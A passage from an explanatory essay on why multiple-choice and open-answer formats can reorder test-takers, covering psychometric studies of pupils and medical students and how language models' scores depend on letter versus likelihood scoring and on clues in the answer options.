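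The correction doesn't turn a multiple-choice score into an open-answer score either, so anyone who wants to know the ranking on open answers has to give an open-answer test. Frary points out that people can recognise the correct spelling of a word they can't spell themselves, and that no theory predicts how much this adds to a score.

### Swaps by chance

Two formats can also produce different orders by chance alone. Of the models in the previous section that know 20% and 30% of the answers, the stronger one has the higher expected score in both formats. But on 200 questions, the weaker one scores higher in about 1% of runs with open answers and 6.5% of runs with four options. If the runs are independent, the two formats produce different orders roughly 7% of the time.

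With 800 questions per format, the disagreement falls to about 0.1%. More data removes chance swaps and makes lasting reversals clearer. Rerunning a model on the same questions removes only part of the luck, because the choice of questions may favour one model. The rest of this section covers reversals that remain with any number of questions.

### Averaging over uneven profiles

Suppose a test covers many topics, a test-taker's mastery of each topic is low, middle or high, and both formats rank these levels correctly. All the scores below are invented.

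| | Easy format | Hard format |
|---|---|---|
| Low mastery of a topic | 30% | 2% |
| Middle mastery | 80% | 20% |
| High mastery | 90% | 70% |
| **Specialist:** high in half the topics, low in the rest | 60% | 36% |
| **Generalist:** middle in every topic | 80% | 20% |

The generalist leads by 20 points in the easy format and trails by 16 in the hard one. The order reverses because floor and ceiling effects change how many points separate the levels of mastery within each topic. In the easy format, going from low to middle mastery adds 50 points, but going from middle to high adds only 10 because middle mastery already scores close to the ceiling. In the hard format, low and middle mastery both score near the floor, so the first step adds 18 points and the second adds 50. Both formats still rank the test-takers correctly within each topic, and luck plays no part in the reversal.

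The specialist doesn't need to be high in exactly half the topics. If L, M and H are the scores for low, middle and high mastery, the specialist leads when the share of topics with high mastery exceeds

(M − L)/(H − L)

This threshold is 50/60, or 83%, in the easy format and 18/68, or 26%, in the hard one. Any specialist with a share between 26% and 83% therefore loses in the easy format and wins in the hard one. All-correct scoring can have the same effect, because requiring several right answers at once pushes lower scores towards zero.

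If every topic score in the hard format were the easy score times a fixed positive number, plus a constant, the averages would follow the same rule and their order could not change. This is why correcting for guessing doesn't change the ranking when no one leaves a question blank, even if scores are uneven across topics.

Neither total gives the true ranking, because the better format depends on what the ranking is for. A school that wants no pupil to fail any topic has reason to prefer the easy format here, while a team looking for someone who can solve hard problems in at least some fields has reason to prefer the harder one. If both goals matter, scores by topic are more useful than either total.

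### Averages over groups

The same arithmetic applies to groups of people. If one school has equal numbers of strong and weak pupils, and another has only middling pupils, the table gives the two schools' averages. The second school leads on the easy test and the first leads on the hard one.

More often, the question is whether a change of format lowers one group's score more than another's. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction, because the effect of the format depends on the group. Suppose that a switch to open answers lowers group A's score from 90% to 80% and group B's from 60% to 40%. B loses twice as many points, but both groups lose 0.81 in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a common scale for ability. If A had instead fallen from 95% to 85%, also a 10-point drop, it would have lost 1.21 in log-odds, more than B.

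Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made this point about memory experiments. Researchers saw recall drop more in one condition than in another and concluded that forgetting was faster there. That conclusion depends on how the probability of recall relates to the quality of what people have stored, and researchers usually assumed only that one rises with the other. In that case, Loftus argued, they can interpret only a crossover interaction, in which the conditions change order, because a suitable rescaling could remove or even reverse any other interaction. He noted that memory researchers raised the point mostly as a caution about floor and ceiling effects.

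If A leads in one format and B leads in the other, no order-preserving rescaling of those four averages can put A ahead in both. But an order-preserving rescaling of individual scores before averaging can change which group is ahead. Replacing 30, 80 and 90 with 2, 20 and 70 kept the scores in the same order but reversed the ranking of the specialist and the generalist.

Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, show how much the gap between two groups can depend on this choice of scale. In one of their invented examples, 20 black and 20 white children take a test with four possible results, from a (lowest) to d. In each group, two children get a and two get d. Of the remaining 16 in each group, 14 black children get b and two get c, while two white children get b and 14 get c. If the results are scored as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the group averages differ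 by 0.73 standard deviations. Changing the spacing between results keeps the children in the same order, but the gap nearly disappears if b and c are almost together and a and d are very far from them, and it grows to 1.20 standard deviations if a is close to b and c is close to d.

In this example, 18 children in each group reach at least level b, 16 white and 4 black children reach at least c, and 2 in each group reach d. Because at least as many white children as black children reach every level, a rescaling that keeps the levels in order can shrink the gap between the averages to zero but can't put the black average ahead. The specialist and the generalist fail this check because all of the generalist's topics reach the middle level, compared with half of the specialist's, but only the specialist reaches the high level in any topic. When each leads at a different level, some rescaling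 that keeps the levels in order will reverse the averages.

Changes in a gap depend more on the choice of scale than the gap itself does. In one of the two American surveys that Bond and Lang analysed, the gap in reading scores grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade on the official scale. Plausible rescalings reversed that growth, and in the other survey they greatly reduced the gap's growth during the early school years. Bond and Lang later wrote that if test scores show only the order of the children, the possible range for the gap's growth is uninformative. A new format could therefore change whether the gap appears to grow, even if every child kept the same rank.

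Using ranks instead of scores doesn't avoid the problem. Bond and Lang point out that percentile ranks are just another rescaling, which gives every step between neighbouring ranks the same value. Averaging a model's ranks over several benchmarks also treats these steps as equal.

### Questions whose curves cross

Two questions can switch order in difficulty if their item response curves have different slopes (a). The table compares a flat open question (a = 0.5) with a steep one (a = 2), both with difficulty b = 0.

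| Ability θ | Flat question | Steep question |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 12% |
| −0.5 | 44% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 62% | 88% |

When the curves for two questions cross, the steeper question is harder for weak test-takers and easier for strong ones. The Rasch model rules this out by giving every question the same slope. In the two-parameter model, the curves for any two questions with different slopes cross at some ability, though perhaps one that nobody in the group has. *Do items order?* objects to both models, arguing that the data should decide whether questions have a fixed order.

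When everyone answers the same questions, crossing curves don't change the order of the test-takers. Both columns rise with ability, so the more able person has the higher expected score on each question and on any set of them. *Assumptions and properties of two-level nonparametric item response theory models* accordingly treats a fixed order of questions as a fourth assumption, separate from the three that put people in order.

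Crossing curves can reverse a ranking when test-takers answer different questions, as they do on alternative versions of an exam and on adaptive tests, which choose each question based on earlier answers. Suppose someone with an ability of −1 takes a version with flat questions, and someone with an ability of −0.5 takes one with steep questions. The weaker person scores 38% and the stronger one 27%, however long the tests are. If a new format gave all the questions a slope of 1, the weaker person would score 27% and the stronger one 38%. Adding a fixed bonus to scores on the steep version wouldn't make the original scores comparable, because the steep version is easier than the flat one for able test-takers.

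Slopes also affect ability estimates in the two-parameter model, which gives more weight to right answers on steep questions. In *Rasch Measurement v. Item Response Theory*, Stemler and Naples (2021) ask whether students with the same score know the same amount, and the answer depends on the model. A pupil who gets one question right, with a slope of 2, ranks above a pupil who gets two right, each with a slope of 0.5, because their weighted totals are 2 and 1. If a new format gave all three questions a slope of 1, the order would reverse, even with the same right and wrong answers. If the one-ability assumptions hold, such a disagreement is due to luck, and longer tests would remove it. If it persists, the pupils are probably good at different kinds of questions.

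Each person's success rate can also be drawn as a curve that falls as questions get harder. *Crossing Person Response Functions* explains that when these curves cross, the order of the people depends on whether the questions are easy or hard. If two curves have the same midpoint but slopes of 2 and 0.5, the person with the steeper curve might lead by 88% to 62% on easy questions and trail by 12% to 38% on hard ones. A harder format would then reverse their order even on the same questions. The curves can cross only if people differ in something besides one ability, and one plausible difference is how uneven their profiles are. In the mastery table, the specialist's average falls by 24 points between the formats and the generalist's by 60.

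### A skill that only one format needs

Some formats require more than knowing the answer. Small language models are a clear example, because testers commonly score them in two ways on the same multiple-choice questions. With letter scoring, the prompt lists the options, and the tester takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. With likelihood scoring, also called cloze scoring, the tester puts the text of each option after the question in turn and compares the probabilities the model assigns to these texts. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) notes that the order of the options cannot matter with likelihood scoring, since the options never appear together in the prompt. With letter scoring, the model must also match the right text to its letter.

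*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) scored 15 base models both ways. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training in following instructions. The table shows some of the results for 1,000 school science questions from ARC-Easy, nearly all with four options. The number in each model's name is roughly its size in billions of parameters, the numerical values it learns in training.

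| Model | Letter scoring | Likelihood scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.0% | 63.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.3% | 80.6% |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 69.6% | 75.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 70.6% | 84.0% |
| Llama3-70B | 97.7% | 89.6% |

StableLM2-1.6B beats the much larger Falcon-7B by 44 points with letters but loses by 5 points with likelihoods. The 5-point gap is unlikely to be luck, since it is nearly three times its standard error of 1.9 points if the scores are independent. Falcon-7B scored at chance with letters but over 80% with likelihoods, so it is implausible that it knows no school science. With letters, it was also within about three points of chance on MMLU and three other four-option tests. Letter scoring also hides differences among weak models. Pythia-1B and Falcon-7B look equal with letters but are 17 points apart with likelihoods.

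Gu and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its training. When it answered MMLU questions with letters, it scored at chance until it had processed about 400 billion tokens, although its likelihood score was already informative. Its letter score then rose and overtook the likelihood score, which levelled off. This is good evidence that answering with letters is a separate skill, which a model can lack even when it has learned some of the answers.

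Likelihood scores depend on the wording of the options as well as on what the model knows. Long answers and unusual words tend to be less probable, so a model may prefer "Bathtub" to "Whirlpool bath" whatever the question is. Testers can correct for this by, for example, dividing the log-probability by the number of characters, or comparing the answer's probability with its probability without the question. On OpenBookQA, another science test, the second correction raised the average score of the 15 models from 33% to 54%. Likelihood scoring also can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above", and it is often the worse measure for strong models. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, Llama3-70B scored 93.7% with letters but 69.0% with likelihoods.

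Newer models still show large differences between the two methods. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families without solved examples. On average, letters gave much higher scores on MMLU (63.6% against 40.1%) and on four other tests of science and general knowledge. Likelihoods gave higher scores on tests that involve completing a text, such as HellaSwag (70.8% against 34.4%). Lee and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned to complete text in training. But nearly all the models scored higher with the same method on a given test, and a loss shared by all models affects their scores more than their ranking, so these averages are only weak evidence of reversals. Letter scoring does leave little room to separate weak models on HellaSwag, where its average is less than ten points above chance.

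Gu and colleagues recommend scoring each model both ways and keeping the better result. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a later family of models, follows this rule on most of its multiple-choice tests but uses only letter scoring for MMLU, because all the relevant models do much better that way. The rule is sensible for measuring small models' knowledge, since it doesn't penalise them for being unable to answer by letter. But scores in the same column can then come from different methods with different ceilings, which makes a gap of a few points between a likelihood score and a letter score hard to interpret.

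### Telling the causes apart

An evaluator who finds that two test-takers have swapped places should first check the size of the gap between them in each format. If either gap is less than about two standard errors, luck alone may explain the swap. A ranking of 20 models contains 190 pairs, so a few swaps are likely from luck alone. The most striking swaps are the most likely to owe something to luck, so it makes sense to confirm them on new questions. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) is about testing whether a rescaling could remove an interaction, which helps when the order has not clearly changed.

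If the reversal lasts, it helps to plot each test-taker's scores by topic, with one format on each axis. If uneven profiles caused the reversal, the points for single topics lie close to one rising curve, while the overall averages can lie well away from it. In the mastery example, every topic score is (30, 2), (80, 20) or (90, 70), but the specialist's average is (60, 36), far above the curve through those points. The topics must not be too broad, since one like "biology" can hide uneven profiles of its own.

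When question curves cross, the order of questions from easiest to hardest differs between weak and strong test-takers, even within one format. If the crossing reversed the ranking because two test-takers had answered different questions, the reversal should disappear when the evaluator compares them only on questions that both answered.

When a person or model lacks a skill that one format needs, their points lie off the common curve in topic after topic, as Falcon-7B's scores did with letters. The evaluator can test the skill directly by asking very easy questions in that format. To check letter scoring, the evaluator can also list the options in reverse, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* does in its protocol. A model that can use letters should mostly choose the same answer under its new letter, while one that can't may keep choosing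 the same letter. Solved examples in the prompt can also help, but Lee and colleagues found that even ten often failed to close the gap between the two methods. A gap that remains after solved examples therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

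## Format effects in tests of people

The argument that a change of format can't reverse a ranking assumes that both formats measure the same ability. Educational psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether multiple-choice and open-answer questions measure the same ability. When the National Board of Medical Examiners, which writes exams for American medical students, introduced multiple choice in the 1950s, some states objected so strongly that they stopped accepting its exams for medical licences (Mee, Pandian and colleagues, 2023, *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test*).

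Critics of multiple choice argue that recognising an answer is different from recalling it. A student may spot the right diagnosis in a list of five but fail to think of it with a real patient. Defenders reply that both tasks depend on the same knowledge and that recall is harder. Both sides expect lower scores on open questions, so a drop in the average doesn't show which side is right. Goecke, Staab and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice*, therefore look at whether people rank in the same order on both formats. If everyone's score falls but the order stays the same, the formats probably measure one ability. A changed order suggests that they measure different abilities, although the order can also change because people are stronger in some topics than others.

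Whether open questions measure something extra affects how much governments spend on testing. Under American federal rules, states should test "higher-order thinking skills" with a variety of methods. According to Hollingworth, Beard and Proctor (2007), in *An Investigation of Item Type in a Standards-Based Assessment*, these rules are based on the assumption that open questions do measure something extra and that it is worth the additional cost. They cite a 1997 estimate that a reasonably reliable score from practical science tasks costs about $102 per pupil.

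### Correlations corrected for unreliability

The usual way to find out is to give the same people both formats and calculate the correlation between their scores. But luck lowers this correlation even if both tests measure exactly the same ability. Psychologists correct for luck by using each test's reliability, which is the correlation they would expect between two equivalent versions of that test:

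corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose a multiple-choice test and an open test each have a reliability of 0.80, and their scores correlate at 0.76. Even two equivalent multiple-choice tests would correlate at only 0.80. Correcting for measurement error gives a correlation of 0.76/0.80 = 0.95, so the two tests measure nearly the same ability.

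Without the correction, the results can look paradoxical. Hollingworth and colleagues cite studies of Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit, in which open-answer scores correlated more strongly with multiple-choice scores than with each other. This would happen if both formats measured the same ability but the open sections were much less reliable, for instance because markers disagreed. If the multiple-choice section had a reliability of 0.9 and each open section 0.5, two open sections would correlate at 0.5, while a multiple-choice section and an open one would correlate at √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67.

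The correction is less trustworthy for short or noisy tests. Hollingworth and colleagues studied tests of about 20 questions with 3,918 pupils in Ohio. In fourth-grade mathematics, the reliability was only 0.32 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.67 for the open ones. Even if both measured the same ability, their scores would correlate at 0.46. The correction therefore divides the observed correlation by 0.46, which more than doubles any error in it.

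In a 2003 synthesis of 67 studies, Rodriguez found that the corrected correlation between scores on multiple-choice and open questions averaged 0.92 when the questions were matched and 0.85 when they were not. Much of the apparent effect of format therefore comes from asking different questions. Squaring these correlations shows that the two formats share 85% of their variance when questions are matched and 72% when they are not. Hollingworth and colleagues quote Rodriguez as writing in 2002 that the two formats measure the same thinking "if we write them to do so". An open question that asks for a single word is close to a multiple-choice question without its options, while an essay also tests whether someone can organise an argument. Goecke and colleagues cite a study in which multiple-choice scores explained only half of the variance in scores on essay-like questions.

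The effect of format may also depend on the subject being tested. Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, gave 199 eighth-graders questions on mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension in three formats with identical content. In Hollingworth and colleagues' summary, the study found little evidence of a format effect in mathematics and weak evidence that the open verbal questions measured something different.

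Some researchers argue that open questions measure something multiple-choice questions don't. *Do Constructed-Response and Multiple-Choice Questions Measure the Same Thing?* reaches this conclusion from several years of introductory economics exams at a university. The part of students' open-answer scores that their multiple-choice scores couldn't explain still predicted how well the students did on a later exam in the same course and in other courses.

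This finding shows that open questions add information, but they would do so even if they measured the same ability as multiple-choice questions. Suppose both formats measure a single ability, each with a reliability of 0.8. The part of the open score that the multiple-choice score can't predict still correlates with that ability at 0.30, because a second noisy measurement corrects some of the error in the first. A more informative test is whether open questions add more than extra multiple-choice questions would. Schult and Sparfeldt found that they added hardly any more when used to predict German pupils' school grades.

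### How much harder open answers are

Few studies of matched questions assign formats at random. In many, the same students answer each question first without options and then with them, so they have already read and thought about the question when they see the options. In one such study, students spent more than three times as long on the open questions (82 minutes) as on the multiple-choice ones (24 minutes).

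Mee and colleagues avoided this problem by adding four randomly assigned questions to each student's exam in a real internal medicine course, two with options and two without. No student saw the same question in both formats. Open questions took students 105 seconds on average, only 27% longer than the 83 seconds for multiple-choice ones. About 176 students answered each open question, and on average 65% of the answers were right, compared with 80% when the same questions had options.

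These figures cover 71 questions. Mee and colleagues started with 100 from a licensing exam, but a panel of physicians judged 29 too ambiguous without answer options. For example, one kind of question asks for the best next step in diagnosis and lists five laboratory tests. Without the list, a student could reasonably give many other answers.

Blind guessing explains very little of the 15-point gap. People who guess blindly should choose every option about equally often, so the share of students who chose the least popular option, on average only 1%, is a rough upper limit on the share who blindly guessed the right answer. Most of the gap probably comes from students who recognised the answer, ruled out other options, or understood from the options what kind of answer the question called for.

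The effect also varied a lot between questions. The correlation between the questions' success rates in the two formats was 0.64, and 13 of the 71 questions were easier without options. Other researchers have suggested that this happens when one wrong option is especially tempting. Mee and colleagues checked whether the most popular wrong option attracted more students on those 13 questions than on the other 58, and found no significant difference. With so few questions, this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

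*On Varying Item Difficulty by Changing the Response Format* (Hohensinn and Kubinger, 2009) compares two versions of three questions from a mathematics test that 3,143 Austrian eighth-graders took. In one version, pupils wrote a number in a grid, and in the other they chose from six options. On one question, 42% of pupils wrote the same wrong number in the grid, twice as many as wrote the right one. That number was also one of the six options, and the two versions were about equally difficult. A second question with a common mistake among its options was also about equally difficult in both versions. On the third question, no mistake was common, and the version with options was somewhat easier. Options may therefore help less when they include common mistakes, though three questions can't establish this.

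The main purpose of their study was to measure how much difficulty a format adds. They used the Rasch model and divided each question's difficulty into two parts:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − σ − γ)))

Here θ is the pupil's ability, σ is the question's own difficulty, and γ is the difficulty the format adds. The baseline format was choosing one option out of six, with γ = 0. For a multiple-response format in which pupils had to select two correct options out of five, γ was 0.35 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.63), so a pupil with an even chance on the baseline version would succeed 41% of the time. This may be partly because a blind guesser who knows that two options are correct succeeds one time in ten, compared with one in six on the baseline version. For written numbers, γ was 0.13, which lowers an even chance to 47%, but the confidence interval (−0.25 to 0.51) includes zero.

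These estimates leave out one pair of questions. In the pair's multiple-response version, the two correct options were the same number written as a fraction and as a division, so a pupil who found one could easily find the other. The model fitted the data acceptably only after Hohensinn and Kubinger stopped treating this pair as matched. Changing a question's format can thus change what the question asks.

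### Whether people keep their order

The formula adds the same γ for every pupil, so it can't show whether some pupils cope better with a format than others. Hohensinn and Kubinger checked this indirectly by testing whether the questions had the same relative difficulty for different groups, such as weak and strong pupils or boys and girls. They removed two of the 31 questions for poor fit, and the other 29 passed the check on the second half of the sample. They concluded that all three formats measured the same competence. This is reasonable evidence, but both removed questions belonged to matched pairs, so removing them may have excluded some cases where format mattered.

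In Mee and colleagues' experiment, each student answered only two questions per format, far too few to rank anyone. But the researchers could check whether students who got a question right also did well on the rest of the exam, which was entirely multiple choice. If open questions measured a different ability, they should correlate less with the rest of the exam than multiple-choice questions do. The average correlation was 0.19 for open questions and 0.18 for multiple choice.

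The comparison slightly favours the open questions, because a question correlates more strongly with the total when closer to half the students get it right. On a normal approximation, the drop in correct answers from 80% to 65% would alone raise a correlation of 0.18 to about 0.20. The observed 0.19 is well within sampling error of that, so there is no sign that the open questions measured anything different. They also have no clear advantage in reliability when testing time is taken into account. Mee and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 50 open questions had a reliability of 0.73 and the matched multiple-choice questions 0.69. Students could answer about 27% more multiple-choice questions in the same time, which would raise the reliability of the multiple-choice test to 0.74.

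Goecke and colleagues tested factual knowledge in subjects from physics to music, with questions such as "What is the capital of Sweden?" The formats were multiple choice with four options, open answer, and open answer with a hint such as the first letter. Their first study included 142 people, tested online, after they excluded dozens who admitted to looking up answers or not taking care. Open questions were clearly harder. In a second study, they compared statistical models in which the formats measured one ability or several, and concluded that the format didn't change what the questions measured. Such models estimate abilities from what many answers have in common and treat the rest as error, so the result applies to underlying knowledge of facts with short answers. People can still rank in a different order on their actual scores.

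An Austrian experiment with a reasoning test fits less well with the idea of one ability. Researchers randomly gave 433 pupils aged 14 to 20 one of two versions of the same 25 puzzles. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing. Pupils either picked the missing pattern from eight options or drew it by filling in squares. The two versions were about equally difficult on average, but the drawing version was more reliable (0.73 compared with 0.57).

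Scores on the drawing version correlated with pupils' mathematics grades at only 0.13, compared with 0.40 for the version with options. The drawing version was more reliable, so it should normally have predicted grades better. After correcting for unreliability in both the tests and the grades, the correlations are about 0.16 and 0.56. Psychologists call a test's correlation with an outside measure it ought to predict its criterion validity.

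One possible explanation is that drawing the answer also consistently measured something else, such as the ability to keep several rules in mind while filling in the squares. This would make scores more reliable without making them a better guide to mathematics. However, only 297 pupils reported their grades, and the gap between the two correlations is about two and a half standard errors. Since nobody took both versions, the experiment also can't show how many pupils would have ranked differently on the other version. The finding is a good reason not to treat reliability as proof that a format measures the right thing, but it is only one result, on an unusual kind of open answer.

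### What examiners learn from mistakes

Two formats can give the same average score and still differ in what a teacher can learn from them. In Birenbaum and Tatsuoka's fraction tests, the two groups did not differ significantly in their average number of correct answers, and both tests were highly reliable, at 0.98 for open answers and 0.97 for multiple choice. But the researchers mainly wanted to know which faulty method each pupil used. For example, a pupil who can add fractions only when the denominators are the same should get the same-denominator questions right and the others wrong.

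The researchers compared each pupil's right and wrong answers with 35 patterns that particular gaps in skill would produce, and assigned the pupil to the closest one. About 85% of pupils who wrote their own answers matched a pattern that was easy to interpret, compared with about 64% of those who answered multiple-choice questions. The written answers also separated questions with equal denominators from those with different denominators more clearly than the multiple-choice answers did.

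Birenbaum and Tatsuoka suggest that pupils given answer options look for shortcuts instead of doing the whole calculation. Because the wrong options came from common mistakes, pupils who hadn't mastered the method could be drawn to a different mistake on each question. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, but their similar averages make this explanation less likely. A school could use either test to rank its pupils, but a teacher deciding what to explain again would learn more from the open one.

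### Boys, girls and format

A format effect too small to matter for any one person can still shift the average of a group. In *Gender Bias in Test Item Formats*, Shear compared the answers of boys and girls in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, using data from 680,165 pupils in 35 countries who took the reading and mathematics tests in 2009, 2012 and 2015. The table shows girls' lead over boys in the United States, in standard deviations of pupils' scores. Negative numbers mean boys were ahead.

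| Year | Reading, open | Reading, multiple choice | Mathematics, open | Mathematics, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| 2012 | 0.25 | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| 2015 | 0.19 | 0.13 | −0.10 | −0.15 |

Girls did relatively better on open questions in both subjects every year. The format never changed which group was ahead, but in 2012 the boys' lead in mathematics almost disappeared on the open questions.

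Shear then used an item response model to estimate how much the gap would change if a test switched entirely from multiple choice to open answers. Averaged over all countries and years, the estimated shift in girls' favour was 0.16 standard deviations in reading and 0.07 in mathematics. The shift favoured girls in all 105 estimates for reading and 98 of the 105 for mathematics, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

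It is less clear that format is the cause, because PISA's open and multiple-choice questions are not matched. For the American pupils, Shear adjusted for each question's difficulty and for broad categories of content, and the format difference remained, but finer differences in content could still contribute. Researchers have suggested that girls write longer, more detailed answers and that boys are more willing to guess, but neither habit has fully explained the pattern.

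The Austrian experiment allows a cleaner comparison because it used matched reasoning puzzles. Boys scored higher in both versions, and their lead did not differ significantly between formats. But the experiment would probably have missed an effect the size of Shear's average in either subject, because with 433 pupils the standard error for a change in the gap is about 0.2 standard deviations, which is larger than either average.

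In Connecticut, the lead in mathematics switched from girls to boys. In 2015, eleventh-graders took a test with both kinds of question, and girls led by 0.14 standard deviations. A year later the state replaced that test with the SAT, a university admissions test with only multiple-choice questions, and boys led by 0.03. Something other than format probably contributed, because a different year group took a different test. The gap also moved by 0.17, more than twice Shear's average estimate for a complete change of format in mathematics, even though the earlier test already included some multiple choice.

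Routine checks for biased questions would miss an effect like this. They look for single questions that are unusually hard for one group, and Shear notes that the typical difference per question is too small for them to flag. The differences still matter because they favor the same group on question after question. Suppose a girls' school and a boys' school, each typical of its sex, have the same average on a multiple-choice reading test. On an open test, the girls' school would lead by about 0.16 standard deviations. In a large league table, where many schools have similar averages, a shift of that size could move both schools many places.

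### High correlations and close ranks

A corrected correlation of 0.92 means that the two formats measure nearly the same ability across a whole year group. It also leaves enough room for many pupils of similar ability to change places. Suppose Hana is 0.25 standard deviations ahead of Ivo in the ability that multiple choice measures, and that abilities in both formats follow a normal distribution. If r is the corrected correlation and d is Hana's lead, then among pairs of pupils like them, the gap in the open format has

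average = r × d
standard deviation = √(2 × (1 − r²))

With r = 0.92, Hana's lead in the open format averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.55. Ivo scores higher if the lead falls more than 0.23 (0.41 standard deviations) below its average, which happens 34% of the time. The next table gives the chance of a swap for other gaps and correlations.

| Gap in multiple-choice ability | r = 0.99 | r = 0.92 | r = 0.85 |
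|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 31% | 43% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 34% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 20% | 28% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 5% | 13% |
| 2 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1% |

None of these swaps is due to luck on the day, because the correction has already removed its effect. With a correlation of 0.92, pupils ranked far apart almost never change places, while pupils ranked close together keep their order not much more than half the time.

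The correlation is also lower in a group with a narrow range of ability. If a university considers only the best tenth of applicants by multiple-choice ability, the correlation within that group falls from 0.92 to 0.69. A researcher who studies all pupils can therefore correctly report that format hardly matters, even though it often determines who comes first among the best applicants.

With tests of ordinary length, luck still changes the order of more pairs of people than format does. If each test has a reliability of 0.8, a multiple-choice test and an open one rank 24% of randomly chosen pairs differently, while two equivalent multiple-choice tests rank 20% differently. As the tests get longer, disagreement between two multiple-choice tests falls towards zero, but disagreement between a multiple-choice test and an open one never falls below 13%.

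## What answer options give away to a language model

Answer options raised medical students' scores by 15 points, and blind guessing explained very little of that gain. Options also help language models, sometimes much more. Part of the models' gain comes from clues that let a model pick the right option without the knowledge or skill the question is supposed to test.

### Getting the point without solving the problem

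A multiple-choice test might include the question "Which real number x satisfies x³ + x = 130?" with the options −5, 5, 6 and 65. A model that can't solve the equation can still choose the correct answer in several ways.

1. It can eliminate options. A negative x makes the sum negative, and 65³ is far more than 130. That leaves 5 and 6, so a guess is right half the time.
2. It can work backwards by trying each option in the equation. Since 125 + 5 = 130, the answer is 5. The model has checked a solution but hasn't found one.
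3. It can retry. Suppose it overlooks the second x, takes the cube root of 130 and gets 5.07. No option matches, so it looks for its mistake or picks the nearest option, 5. Without options it would have answered 5.07 and scored nothing.
4. It can compare the options and ignore the question. Someone who wrote −5 or 6 might have made a small slip on the way to 5, which makes 5 a good guess.

In other questions the right answer is the odd one out. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, describe a school science question about which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only these options, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine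 with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle.

There is direct evidence of models picking the option nearest to a wrong answer they calculated. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models 670 calculation problems about the atmosphere, once with four options and once without options, where the models had to write a program that computed the answer. When a model's program gave an answer that was far off, the model often reached the same wrong number in the multiple-choice version and then chose the closest option. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its number was not among the options.

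Options can also mislead a model. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tests five commercial models on matched questions about long recordings, with and without answer options. In 19% of cases a model succeeded only with options, and in 6% only without them. On one question, all five models answered correctly without options, but four switched to a more dramatic wrong answer when it was listed.

### Answers without questions

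To measure how much the options alone reveal, Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer without seeing the question. They tested it on questions it had not trained on. The last column of the table shows these scores corrected for guessing.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
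| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the additional wrong options. The extra options lowered the chance floor by 15 points, but the small model did slightly better than on MMLU, probably because machine-written options are easier to tell from the original ones. Removing such clues is difficult. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag questions chosen to reduce such flaws, but the small model scored 93% on it and 87% on HellaSwag.

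The experiment shows that right and wrong options differ in systematic ways, but not how much these differences add to a model's ordinary score. The small model was trained on each benchmark's options, and without that training it scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. As Chandak and colleagues note, a model that is also given the question need not use clues in the options. If a model can already answer 90% of the questions without these clues, they can raise its score only on the other 10%.

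Models can pick up some of these clues without special training. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. The model scored 38% when it saw only the answer options. A preference for one letter can also produce a score above chance if that letter is often correct, so Ovcharov presented the options in eight different orders. The model chose the right answer in all eight orders for about 1,400 questions (11.8%), compared with an expected 0.2 questions from blind guessing.

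### Reasoning with the options in view

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) measured how much models gain when they see the question and the options together. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Some were reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Most other models also reason in writing if the prompt asks them to. The researchers presented the questions in five ways:

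| Presentation | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Options only | Reasons about the options and picks one without seeing the question |
| Question with options | Reasons with both in view, then picks an option |
| Question only | Reasons and writes its own answer |
| Question first, options later | Reasons without options, then sees them and picks one |
| "None of the above" | Picks from a list in which this option has replaced one of the others |

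They define exploitation as the accuracy that a model gains from options beyond what guessing would add:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

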